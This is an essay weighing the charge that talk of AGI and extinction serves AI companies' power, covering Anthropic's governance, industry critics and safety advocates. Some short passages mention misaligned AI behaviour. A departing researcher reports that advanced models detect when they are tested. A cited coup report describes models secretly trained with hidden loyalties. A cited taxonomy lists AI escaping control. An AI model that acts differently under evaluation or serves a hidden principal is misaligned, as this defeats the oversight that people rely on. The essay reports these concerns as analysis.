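Doctorow's theory fits Anthropic and OpenAI less well, because they haven't run out of customers. It also gives ideas a larger role than he suggests. He thinks investors backed AI because they knew how much executives would like "a workplace without workers", even if the AI couldn't do the job. That vision is also a story about the future, and it closely resembles the promise of AGI. Share prices can explain why companies need to promise growth, but not why the promise of AI raised more money than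 the metaverse.

Doctorow doubts that AI can do the jobs it is supposed to take, but businesses that spend more than $10 million a year on Claude have presumably found work it can do. There could still be a bubble, as there was when investors overpaid for railways that worked well.

Economies of scale could also explain the concentration, regardless of what people believe about AGI. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model. With a million users, it has to recover $1,000 from each, but with a billion users it needs only $1. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, and either makes it harder for a small company to compete. AI Now makes a similar point about the firms that already had the most data and computing power.

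A critic can reply that companies had to choose to pursue scale. OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars in hardware to build AGI, and a company that wanted to transcribe Māori speech would never have reached that conclusion. The ambition to build AGI therefore probably explains why these companies began spending so much, while economies of scale explain why so few others could do the same.

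### Has anyone lost their monopoly?

Without talk of AGI, fewer companies might have built the most advanced AI. Google already owned DeepMind and employed many of the best researchers when OpenAI's founders set out to compete with it, and some of OpenAI's staff later founded Anthropic. If the founders of both companies had not believed in AGI, Google might well have had the industry to itself.

The critics could accept this and still be right about money and power. The story may have helped create several very large companies instead of one, while drawing far more capital into all of them. The market is more competitive for chatbot customers than it might have been, but having four giant companies instead of one may not feel very different to a resident who doesn't want a data centre or a data labeller in Nairobi.

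Chinese developers have done more to weaken the leaders' position. Several publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download, adapt and run the models without asking permission. When DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors feared that AI would need less computing power than they had thought. Nvidia later more than recovered the loss.

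American companies use these models too. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said it relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because Qwen was good, fast and cheap. A buyer with that alternative doesn't need to believe that only a few trusted builders can supply AI. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, so a belief in AGI can also lead people to give their models away.

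Downloadable models weaken control over AI models more than control over computing power. A large model still needs expensive chips to run, and a company without its own will usually rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones. This delay matters little for customer service, but a lot if the first company to automate AI research keeps increasing its lead, as both boomers and doomers expect.

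### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic has divided its own power to try to answer the charge that it concentrates power. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of shares. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains how the share classes work.

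| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
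| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make sure that Anthropic's managers consider the public as well as profit. Its trustees have the legal power to elect and remove most of the company's directors, and they have no financial stake in the company. One of the five seats is empty. The others are held by the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity.

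The founders also have a great deal of power. The seven each own about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 9% of the company in total, but their special share carries just over half of the general votes. It lapses only after the number of founders remaining has been below three for 90 days. Anthropic tells public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

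This kind of founder control doesn't require a story about AGI. Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes at Meta, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that shares in technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors seem willing to give up votes when they expect to make money.

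The founders don't seem to be motivated by ordinary greed, either. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. But the special share lets them keep the same control after they have given the money away.

Amazon and Google own non-voting stock in Anthropic, and the company's trust can appoint directors who might refuse a profitable but dangerous product. Power is therefore more divided than in a company that answers only to its largest investors. But investors can still have influence without votes. Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business $121.3 billion and would struggle to train a model if its suppliers turned against it. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 and still helped to defeat it.

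Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Gebru and Hao would probably object instead that nobody outside Anthropic's circle chose the trustees. The trustees might protect the public very well, but if they don't, the people whose data trained Claude, or whose jobs it may take, have no way to remove them.

The trust spreads control among more people but doesn't make it democratic. It would have satisfied Sutskever and Brockman in 2017, when they feared a single dictator. A dispute over whether to release a lucrative model would show whether the trustees can use their powers, especially if the founders and most of the staff favored release.

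### Data that could settle the question

The valuation of Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, comes close to measuring what the promise of superintelligence alone is worth to investors. AI Now cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the company was already worth $30 billion. It had no product or sales and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so investors could only have been paying for the promise and the people.

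It is difficult to separate the effect of promising superintelligence from that of Sutskever's reputation. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, also started a company, Thinking Machines Lab, which investors valued at about $12 billion in July 2025, before it had released anything. She promised AI that people could understand and customise, and talked much less about superintelligence. A famous founder's company could apparently be valued in the billions without the grander promise. The remaining difference between the valuations of her company and Sutskever's could reflect the promise of superintelligence, his reputation or the mood of the investors who met them. Comparing several dozen AI start-ups, matched by their founders' experience and their sales, would give a better estimate of the promise's effect.

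Investors' own forecasts would help even more. Before a bank or fund buys shares, its analysts usually forecast the company's sales and profits. Those forecasts could show how much of the $1.5 trillion price rests on ordinary business, such as selling coding tools and office software over the next five years, and how much rests on a small chance that Anthropic will automate most of the economy. If most of it rests on that chance, the forecasts would support the critics' argument. Courts sometimes force companies to disclose such documents, and the lawsuits over AI may eventually make some public.

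Anthropic's shares now trade every day, which allows another test. Researchers could compare how the price moves when the company reports its sales with how it moves when a well-known scientist changes a forecast of when AGI will arrive. They would have to exclude forecasts that coincide with news of a new model, since a new model can raise sales even if AGI never arrives. A few months of trading won't be enough, because many other things, such as interest rates or a scandal at Nvidia, also move the price.

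Measuring control requires different data. If developers had to report their computing power and sales every quarter, regulators could see whether the leaders were increasing their lead and whether start-ups using downloadable models were gaining customers. They could then compare AI with other industries that have high fixed costs, such as chipmaking, where a few companies dominate without promising AGI. If AI turned out to be no more concentrated than chipmaking, the promise of AGI would probably have made the industry larger without making it more concentrated.

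## How do those who expect utopia or extinction answer the charge?

People who warn of extinction mostly reply that they aren't helping the AI companies, and many of them want to stop those companies from building their most advanced systems. Company leaders, who can't make that reply, argue that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to lead, and they promise to share the benefits. The people who only warn have the stronger defence, although critics have a good answer to part of it.

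### Warnings older than the companies

The fear of AI is older than ChatGPT, so nobody made it up to sell the product. In 1965, fifty years before OpenAI's launch, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of AI by the early 2000s, and Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003.

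Good's paper also gives the critics some support, because it opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. It already combined the promise and the danger with a call to hurry. Good later changed his mind. According to the writer James Barrat, he wrote in 1998 that "survival" should probably be replaced by "extinction", since international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

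The critics' best rejoinder is that people who spread these warnings also helped create the AI companies. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, and only later decided that making one safe had to come first. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through that institute's annual conference. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly by influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

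Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the investments and the grant are on public record. A founder who hears that AGI is possible, near and deadly in the wrong hands may well conclude that he should build it himself. Yudkowsky considers the launch of OpenAI a disaster for humanity's chances of survival, so he would accept much of this history. It shows that his warnings backfired, but not that he was insincere or wrong about the danger. Anyone who issues similar warnings now should think about which listeners have the money to act on them.

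### People who lost something by warning

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He was 75, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, stayed in academia while many colleagues joined companies, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit to work on safer kinds of AI. Donors who worry about extinction helped fund it, so he has gained some research money from the cause, though surely less than an AI company would have offered.

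Jacob Coxon gave up more than either of them, relative to what he had. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He had spent three years at the two companies but only four months at Anthropic, where employees own none of their shares until they have stayed six months. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left before receiving his. Coxon told her, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

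He seems to have meant what he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so a cynic could say he stood to gain by making AI sound powerful. But he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, and AI shares fell during the alarm he set off.

Coxon's evidence is narrower than the reaction to it suggested. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, since a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also said that advanced models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less informative. His evidence was therefore mainly about the companies' incentives and his colleagues' beliefs. It supports the critics in one respect, because he said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

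One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further than Coxon. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had long presented itself as the responsible company and, according to Fortune, had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". A public admission that the company didn't know how to make its product safe seems unlikely to have been part of that marketing.

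Critics usually reply that such warnings advertise the product whatever the speaker intends. Coxon's phrase "superhuman systems that can hack anything", for example, would work well in an advertisement. He gave up shares to say this, which is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it also makes him more convincing and so could make the advertising more effective. Investors paid a high price for Anthropic's shares two months later, but that doesn't show whether his sacrifice had this effect, because the company's sales were also rising quickly.

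### The calls for a halt

Many of the people who warn of extinction also demand that governments stop the AI companies' work, which they would be unlikely to do if their warnings served those companies. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international treaty against building superintelligence. They want inspectors to monitor the advanced chips needed to train AI, and suggest that nobody should be allowed to have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Leading companies train their models on tens of thousands or more. As a last resort, Yudkowsky and Soares would have governments destroy an illegal data centre by force.

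A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed, as did political opponents such as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, but the heads of the leading AI companies didn't. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

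A halt wouldn't necessarily put the companies out of business at once, because they could keep selling the models they already had. They might even make more money for a while, since they could stop paying to train new ones and wouldn't have to fear being overtaken by a rival. But Anthropic needs much better models to pay for the computing it has already ordered. A lasting ban would leave it with the bills and a product that hardly improved, and its shareholders would be among the biggest losers.

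Gebru and Hao object above all to a few people making decisions for everyone. The signatories' demand for public buy-in also addresses that objection, because the ban they asked for would continue until the public agreed to lift it. This is nearly the opposite of the "coded message" that the good people should build the machine.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an earlier call of this kind, an open letter, signed by Musk, that asked for a six-month pause. Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors answered that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and ignored the harm that companies were already causing. They thought regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploited workers. On this view, a call for a halt leads the public to think the machine is nearly a god, and since the halt probably won't come, the companies get the publicity without having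 to stop their work.

That is possible, and Musk is the best example, since in 2023 he asked others to pause while preparing to compete with them. But it describes Yudkowsky and Bengio poorly, because they have no rival product to build during the pause. The objection would also apply to Gebru, whose own proposals for stricter liability haven't become law either, and nobody would say that she helps the companies by making them.

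A halt raises a different problem about power. To enforce one, an international body would have to know where every large collection of advanced chips was and be able to shut it down. Mueller fears this kind of control over computing. Governments would hold it rather than companies, so it isn't what Gebru and Hao accuse the industry of wanting, but a bad government could abuse it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that risk because they think the alternative is human extinction.

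### When a speaker's interest matters

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a claim can be true even if someone profits from it. Critics seldom deny this, but they can fairly reply that people have to take some claims on trust, and that the speaker's interests matter in those cases.

One reason for expecting superintelligence is Good's argument that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Anyone can look for a weak step in that argument, regardless of who employed Good. Amodei gave another reason in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, where he wrote that from inside Anthropic he could "feel the pace of progress, and the clock ticking down". Outsiders can't check that feeling. Amodei knows more than almost anybody about unreleased models, but his company was also about to sell shares, and both facts should affect how much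 weight his feeling gets.

The charge of self-interest hurts the credibility of company leaders more than Yudkowsky's, because he makes his arguments to the public and has no secret models to report on. The companies could reduce the damage by letting independent evaluators see what their executives see. Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly do this if they were free to publish their findings.

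### Concentrated power as a catastrophe

Some people who warn of extinction say they too think AI could concentrate power disastrously, and that the critics have overlooked how much the two groups agree. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) divided the dangers into four kinds: people who use AI to do harm, races that push companies and armies to cut corners, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. The harmful uses include censorship and mass surveillance that "irreversibly concentrate power". They also wrote that a permanent dystopia would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

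All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, which in the same year organised a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction that Altman and Amodei signed. But Hendrycks and colleagues suggested putting general-purpose AI under public control, rather than putting those two in charge, and making AI developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause, as Gebru wants.

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that MacAskill helped to found. They note that a would-be dictator has always needed many other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or leak the plan. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, the dictator would no longer need their consent.

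The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Somebody might secretly train a system to serve one person while appearing to serve everybody. Or one group might get sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. Davidson and his co-authors name the leaders of AI companies among the people who could attempt this, so they hardly treat those leaders as natural guardians. They recommend checking models for secret loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the most powerful ones.

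Amodei ranked AI companies fourth among those who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He called this "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of such a company. Companies have no army or legal authority, he wrote, but they could use their products to "brainwash" an enormous number of customers. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance could supervise them adequately.

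These lists are good evidence against the idea that concern about extinction makes people forget about power. The critics can answer that most of the scenarios are about a dramatic seizure of power in the future, whereas companies have been gaining power for years by ordinary means such as buying chips, hiring researchers and lobbying. Someone could check every model for secret loyalties and still leave a few firms in control of the industry.

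Amodei does discuss the ordinary kind of concentrated power. He argued that democracy depends partly on governments and businesses needing citizens to work, and that citizens would lose much of their bargaining power if AI did the work. He noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune reached about 2% of American economic output, which would be about $600 billion today, and that Musk already had about $700 billion. He could imagine personal fortunes in the trillions. His remedies included heavier taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular, and he wrote that those leading the boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

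Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, but they kept a majority of the general votes when the company sold shares ten months after the essay.

Some of the safety movement's remedies would also concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict access to the most dangerous models so that terrorists can't use them to design a virus. Every such restriction leaves fewer people with access and gives them an advantage over everyone else. The movement recognises this conflict between preventing misuse and preventing concentrated power. It has proposed public control and outside access to address the conflict, but hasn't resolved it.

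### "Others will do so nearly as fast"

Unlike Yudkowsky, company leaders have to defend building powerful AI. Amodei gave the fullest version of their argument in the January essay, which ran to 38 pages according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe is so simple. In his view, if one company doesn't build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". If every company in every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop when AI was worth so much to their economies and armies.

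He therefore proposed that democracies refuse to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which might delay China by several years. They could use part of that lead to build AI more carefully, with laws to restrain the race among their own companies. Anthropic's role in this plan is to be one of the careful builders at the front.

The critics first dispute the word "untenable". In September, eight months after the essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and by November he was proposing legal speed limits. He had written in January that better evidence of danger might justify much stronger action, and the summer's hacking incidents could count as such evidence. Evidence of danger makes a slowdown more desirable, but it makes one more feasible only if it also changes what rivals are willing to do. Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace within hours, though China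 hadn't agreed to anything. Their endorsements suggest that the two men were easier to persuade than Amodei had thought, at least in words.

The argument also has a gap. If others would build powerful AI nearly as fast without Anthropic, then Anthropic does little harm by taking part, but it needs another reason to think it does much good. Amodei has to believe that a careful company at the front greatly affects how safely everyone builds AI but barely affects how fast they build it. He can cite Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and its published safety research as examples of the effect on safety, but in November he admitted that being in front also speeds up the field.

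Gebru described a pattern in which founders warn about a rival and then compete with it. That pattern also doesn't support the argument that a careful builder can moderate the race. One such company might have done so, but founders have started several, usually in the name of safety or openness, and each has added another competitor.

Émile Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objected on different grounds, complaining that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent. This objection would stand even if Amodei were right that someone else would build the technology, because a company can't excuse its conduct by saying that another would have done the same. It could reasonably ask for rules that apply to every company, though, and Amodei has now done that.

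Torres's complaint also shows that not all the critics think the danger is imaginary. If the technology is extremely dangerous, the people warning about it are partly right, and the dispute with them is about who gets to decide.

### Promises to share the benefits

Both Amodei and Altman say they want the benefits of AI to reach everyone. They have different plans for getting there.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guessed that about half of AI's benefits for health could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. In what he called a "dream scenario", sub-Saharan Africa would also reach China's current income per person in that time. He stressed that this wouldn't happen by default and would take philanthropy, political campaigning and help from AI developers.

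His plan for international politics is in tension with this. He proposed an "entente" in which democracies would get ahead in AI, block their adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to become militarily superior. They would then offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for support. He hoped even the adversaries would eventually accept, leading to an "eternal 1991" in which democracies kept the dominance they seemed to have when the Soviet Union collapsed.

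An offer like this works only if the coalition can also withhold what it offers. A country that declined to support it would presumably have to wait for the medicines, or at least for the AI that discovers them. Amodei would reply that democracies are the best available holders of such power, and that otherwise dictatorships would hold it. He may be right, but his plan for sharing AI requires a few countries to control it first, together with the private companies whose "close cooperation" he thinks they need. Barkett notes that the people in poor countries whom the essay presents as beneficiaries have no part in deciding what anyone builds.

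Altman talks less about geopolitics and more about access. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he announced that "the takeoff has started". In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he says researchers should solve alignment first, then aim to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

A year later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expanded on this in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They promised "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth and wrote that a small number of institutions must not control most of AI's capability or take most of the gains. They wanted an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary. They also aimed to build an automated AI researcher, and expected AI to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

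They compared AI to electricity arriving in a rural American town in the 1920s, when most rural Americans had no electricity. Private power companies had invented and improved the technology, but they thought rural lines would cost too much for so few customers, and by the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten was connected. The federal government then began lending money to cooperatives owned by farmers, which brought power to nearly every farm within about twenty years.

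Farmers who owned a cooperative could vote on who ran it. Someone with a personal AGI from OpenAI would be more like a utility customer, free to use the product for almost anything but unable to decide its price or rules. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that some users loved, then restored it for paying customers after users protested. The users had some influence, as customers usually do, but OpenAI still made the decision.

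Altman and Pachocki use "power" mostly to mean what a person can do with AI, while critics like Hao use it to mean who decides how companies build and run AI. A company could keep the promise to give everybody a powerful tool without addressing the critics' complaint. In private emails in 2015, Altman proposed both giving AI to many people and having five men settle the difficult questions.

OpenAI's most recent statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), comes closer to addressing the critics' concern. In it, Altman and Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that commercial competition helps prevent concentration of power. But competition among a handful of companies gives the public no say in what they build. A limit on capability set by someone other than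 the companies would do more than competition to address the critics' concern.

### Denying prophecy and practising it

Amodei agrees with the critics about religious language. In the 2024 essay he wrote that he was often put off by people, including heads of AI companies, who talk about the world after AGI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, and to view practical goals "in essentially religious terms". In 2026 he made the same complaint about "doomerism", which he described as thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way, and added in a footnote that prophecies of salvation and of doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

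Barkett thinks the denial is part of the performance. Amodei rejects prophecy, then predicts that most diseases will be prevented or cured, human lifespans will double and democracy will win a lasting victory. Barkett calls this "self-exemption", in which a writer criticises a fault in other people and then commits it, with extra credibility because he seems to have noticed the problem. The investor Albert Wenger was harsher, writing in Continuations' *Machina Deus* that he saw humanity's old desire for a god to rule it behind the numbers and footnotes.

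Barkett doesn't accuse Amodei of bad faith. Amodei and Altman lead rival companies and have very different styles, yet their 2024 essays work in much the same way. Barkett infers that their position pushes them to write like this. Someone who runs an AI company under public scrutiny and without settled rules needs to explain why the company should exist, and a grand account of the future does that. If so, replacing Altman or Amodei with a more modest person wouldn't change much.

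Two essays are a small sample for such a conclusion, and the two men could have been influenced by the same books and friends. The evidence on Altman is particularly thin. Barkett treats one sentence in *The Intelligence Age*, which says that the story won't be entirely positive, as Altman's version of self-exemption, but Altman is conceding a risk there, not denying that he is a prophet.

Barkett also suggests judging whether a caveat is honest or decorative by whether it narrows the claims that follow. By that test Amodei does better than Barkett allows. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and he rejects a sudden singularity because experiments take time, cells grow at their own speed and some systems are too chaotic to predict. He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and presents the "eternal 1991" as an optimistic possibility that would be very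 hard to achieve. These limits make his forecast less like a prophecy. So does predicting faster medical research within a stated number of years, because people can see whether the prediction fails, a risk prophets usually avoid.

Barkett is more convincing about inevitability. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural, Industrial and Intelligence Ages as if each led naturally to the next. He sums up the science as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose to pay for it. The comparison stops in 2024, before the best example appeared. In January 2026 Amodei called humanity's passage through this period "inevitable" and wrote that powerful AI had probably been certain to arrive since the invention of the transistor, or perhaps since people learned to control fire.

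Nobody can test a claim like that. It also makes the decision of a few people to leave OpenAI and start Anthropic look like a minor step in a process that began in the Stone Age. They could have spent their careers campaigning for a treaty instead. Amodei has reasons for thinking that would have failed, but they concern politics rather than the invention of fire, and people can argue over them.

His treatment of Yudkowsky's side has a similar weakness. He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power as a "vague conceptual argument" mistaken for proof, and says that people who don't build AI every day badly misjudge how often neat theories fail. He may be right about the theory, but if only people who build AI can judge the danger properly, the public has to rely on the companies' employees to tell it whether the companies should keep building AI. Coxon and Hubinger both built AI every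 day, and they were more alarmed than their employer sounded in public.

### "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence"

Some of the sharpest criticism of rule by trusted AI builders comes from people who work for them. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, works on AI safety at OpenAI. In July 2026 he published *All Watched Over* on his blog, Windows on Theory, after a conversation with Altman about AGI. He wrote that the views were his own, not those of Altman, OpenAI or Harvard.

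Barak's title comes from the same 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan that gave Amodei the title *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barak points out that the poem inspired Californian computer hobbyists in the 1970s who wanted to take computing away from large institutions. Computers were then huge and expensive, and many people on the left associated them with the military. The hobbyists thought small, cheap ones could set people free, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

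Barak sees a very different future in Amodei's essay. Amodei speculates, with considerable doubt, that AI systems might one day give people resources based on what the systems decide is worth rewarding. Barak compares this to a parent who provides for children and decides when to punish them, and finds it close to a benevolent dictatorship. Amodei also calls powerful AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Barak asks whether that country would be ruled by the company that owns the datacenter or by the AI.

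Barak expects AI to become far more intelligent than people by using more computing power, data and electricity. He therefore thinks concentrated power may be the "default path", but he denies that safety requires it. He argues that governments have often cited threats to justify taking away freedom, and that some of those threats were real. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with actual terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. People later decided that the protection hadn't justified the loss of freedom.

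He concludes that no single entity should be in charge, whether the government, a "safety conscious" laboratory or a well-behaved AI. He compares this to the American constitution, which relies on checks and balances because not all presidents are saints. He also rejects the idea of holding great power briefly and then handing it back, because he doubts that people can reach a decentralised future by centralised means, just as violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

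Barak works for OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, so he has an interest in criticising Amodei's vision. But his argument applies equally to his own employer, and much of his conclusion resembles what Gebru and Hao argue. They differ from him mostly in what they expect from the technology. He blames people who hate AI for refusing to engage with it and so giving up their chance to shape it, while Gebru and Hao want people to question whether anyone should build general-purpose systems at all.

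The main difficulty is that the most advanced AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, as Barak himself says. The hobbyists in his history succeeded partly because chips were getting cheaper, and an ordinary family could eventually afford a computer as good as the old institutional machines. Barak wants people to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, and he worries that America is falling behind on models that anyone can download. But a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has little reason to give it away, and he doesn't explain who would make it do so. The terrorists whom Hendrycks and Amodei fear can also download these models, which is one reason companies give for keeping their best models to themselves.

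## Does the argument still hold if AI is as powerful as its makers say?

Barak expects AI to become far more intelligent than people and concludes that no single institution should control it. Gebru, Bender and Hanna also object to the power of AI companies, but they think those companies are passing off a weak product as a godlike one, a claim that was easier to believe in 2021 than it is at the end of 2026.

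### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. She, Bender and two colleagues presented it in March 2021. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. To answer a question, it repeatedly picks a likely next word and adds it to the text. The paper argued that such a system strings language together "without any reference to meaning", as a parrot can say hello without greeting anyone.

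Bender had set out the reasoning in 2020 with another linguist, Alexander Koller. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns so well that it can cut the line and reply in one person's place. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has only seen the words and knows nothing about bears or sticks.

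Much of the 2021 paper covered other problems, including the energy that large models use and the prejudices they absorb from unfiltered web pages. It also warned that people see a mind behind any fluent text. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation read smoothly, so the police had no hint that it was wrong. These arguments would still apply to a model that excelled at mathematics.

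In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna turned the point about meaning into a case against the whole industry. They describe AI as elaborate autocomplete that regularly makes things up, and call talk of existential risk a scam, according to Leigh Phillips's summary in Jacobin, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Their position hadn't softened by May 2026. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), an episode of their podcast, Bender described AI agents, models that can act through other software, as "synthetic text extruding machines" that people had connected to other programs "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". In a BBC article quoted by Tech Policy Lab that month, she called the companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power".

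Gebru told a Guardian columnist much the same, saying that people who describe AI systems as conscious are "actually doing marketing for these companies" (reposted by Tafani as *when you talk about these systems as conscious*). In October she accused the companies of selling faulty systems as all-knowing.

In all these statements, the political argument depends partly on an engineering argument about how capable AI is. If AI is weak, companies that warn it could end humanity are boasting about their product, and they are offering to protect the public from a danger that doesn't exist.

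Many researchers once shared some of this doubt. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers. According to the AI Now Institute, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84% thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for it.

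That finding records opinion at the time about particular methods. Developers have since relied more on rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, such as working programs and correct sums, and less on imitating text alone. The forecast is hard to score because a respondent could say that this was a new approach, or that AGI still hasn't arrived. The same survey found that 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned even if private companies developed it. Evidently, most of these researchers could have a view on who should own AGI without thinking it was close.

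### The evidence of late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

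Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not some similar statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the whole proof. Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules of the code had compiled without an error.

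Claude couldn't have parroted this proof, because nobody had published one. Bender could answer that Lean is only form, a set of symbols and rules for rearranging them, so a system can excel at it and still know nothing about things in the world, such as bears. That is a reasonable answer to a question about meaning. But she would then have to accept that a machine can do some of the hardest intellectual work by rearranging symbols, and customers and governments care about the work.

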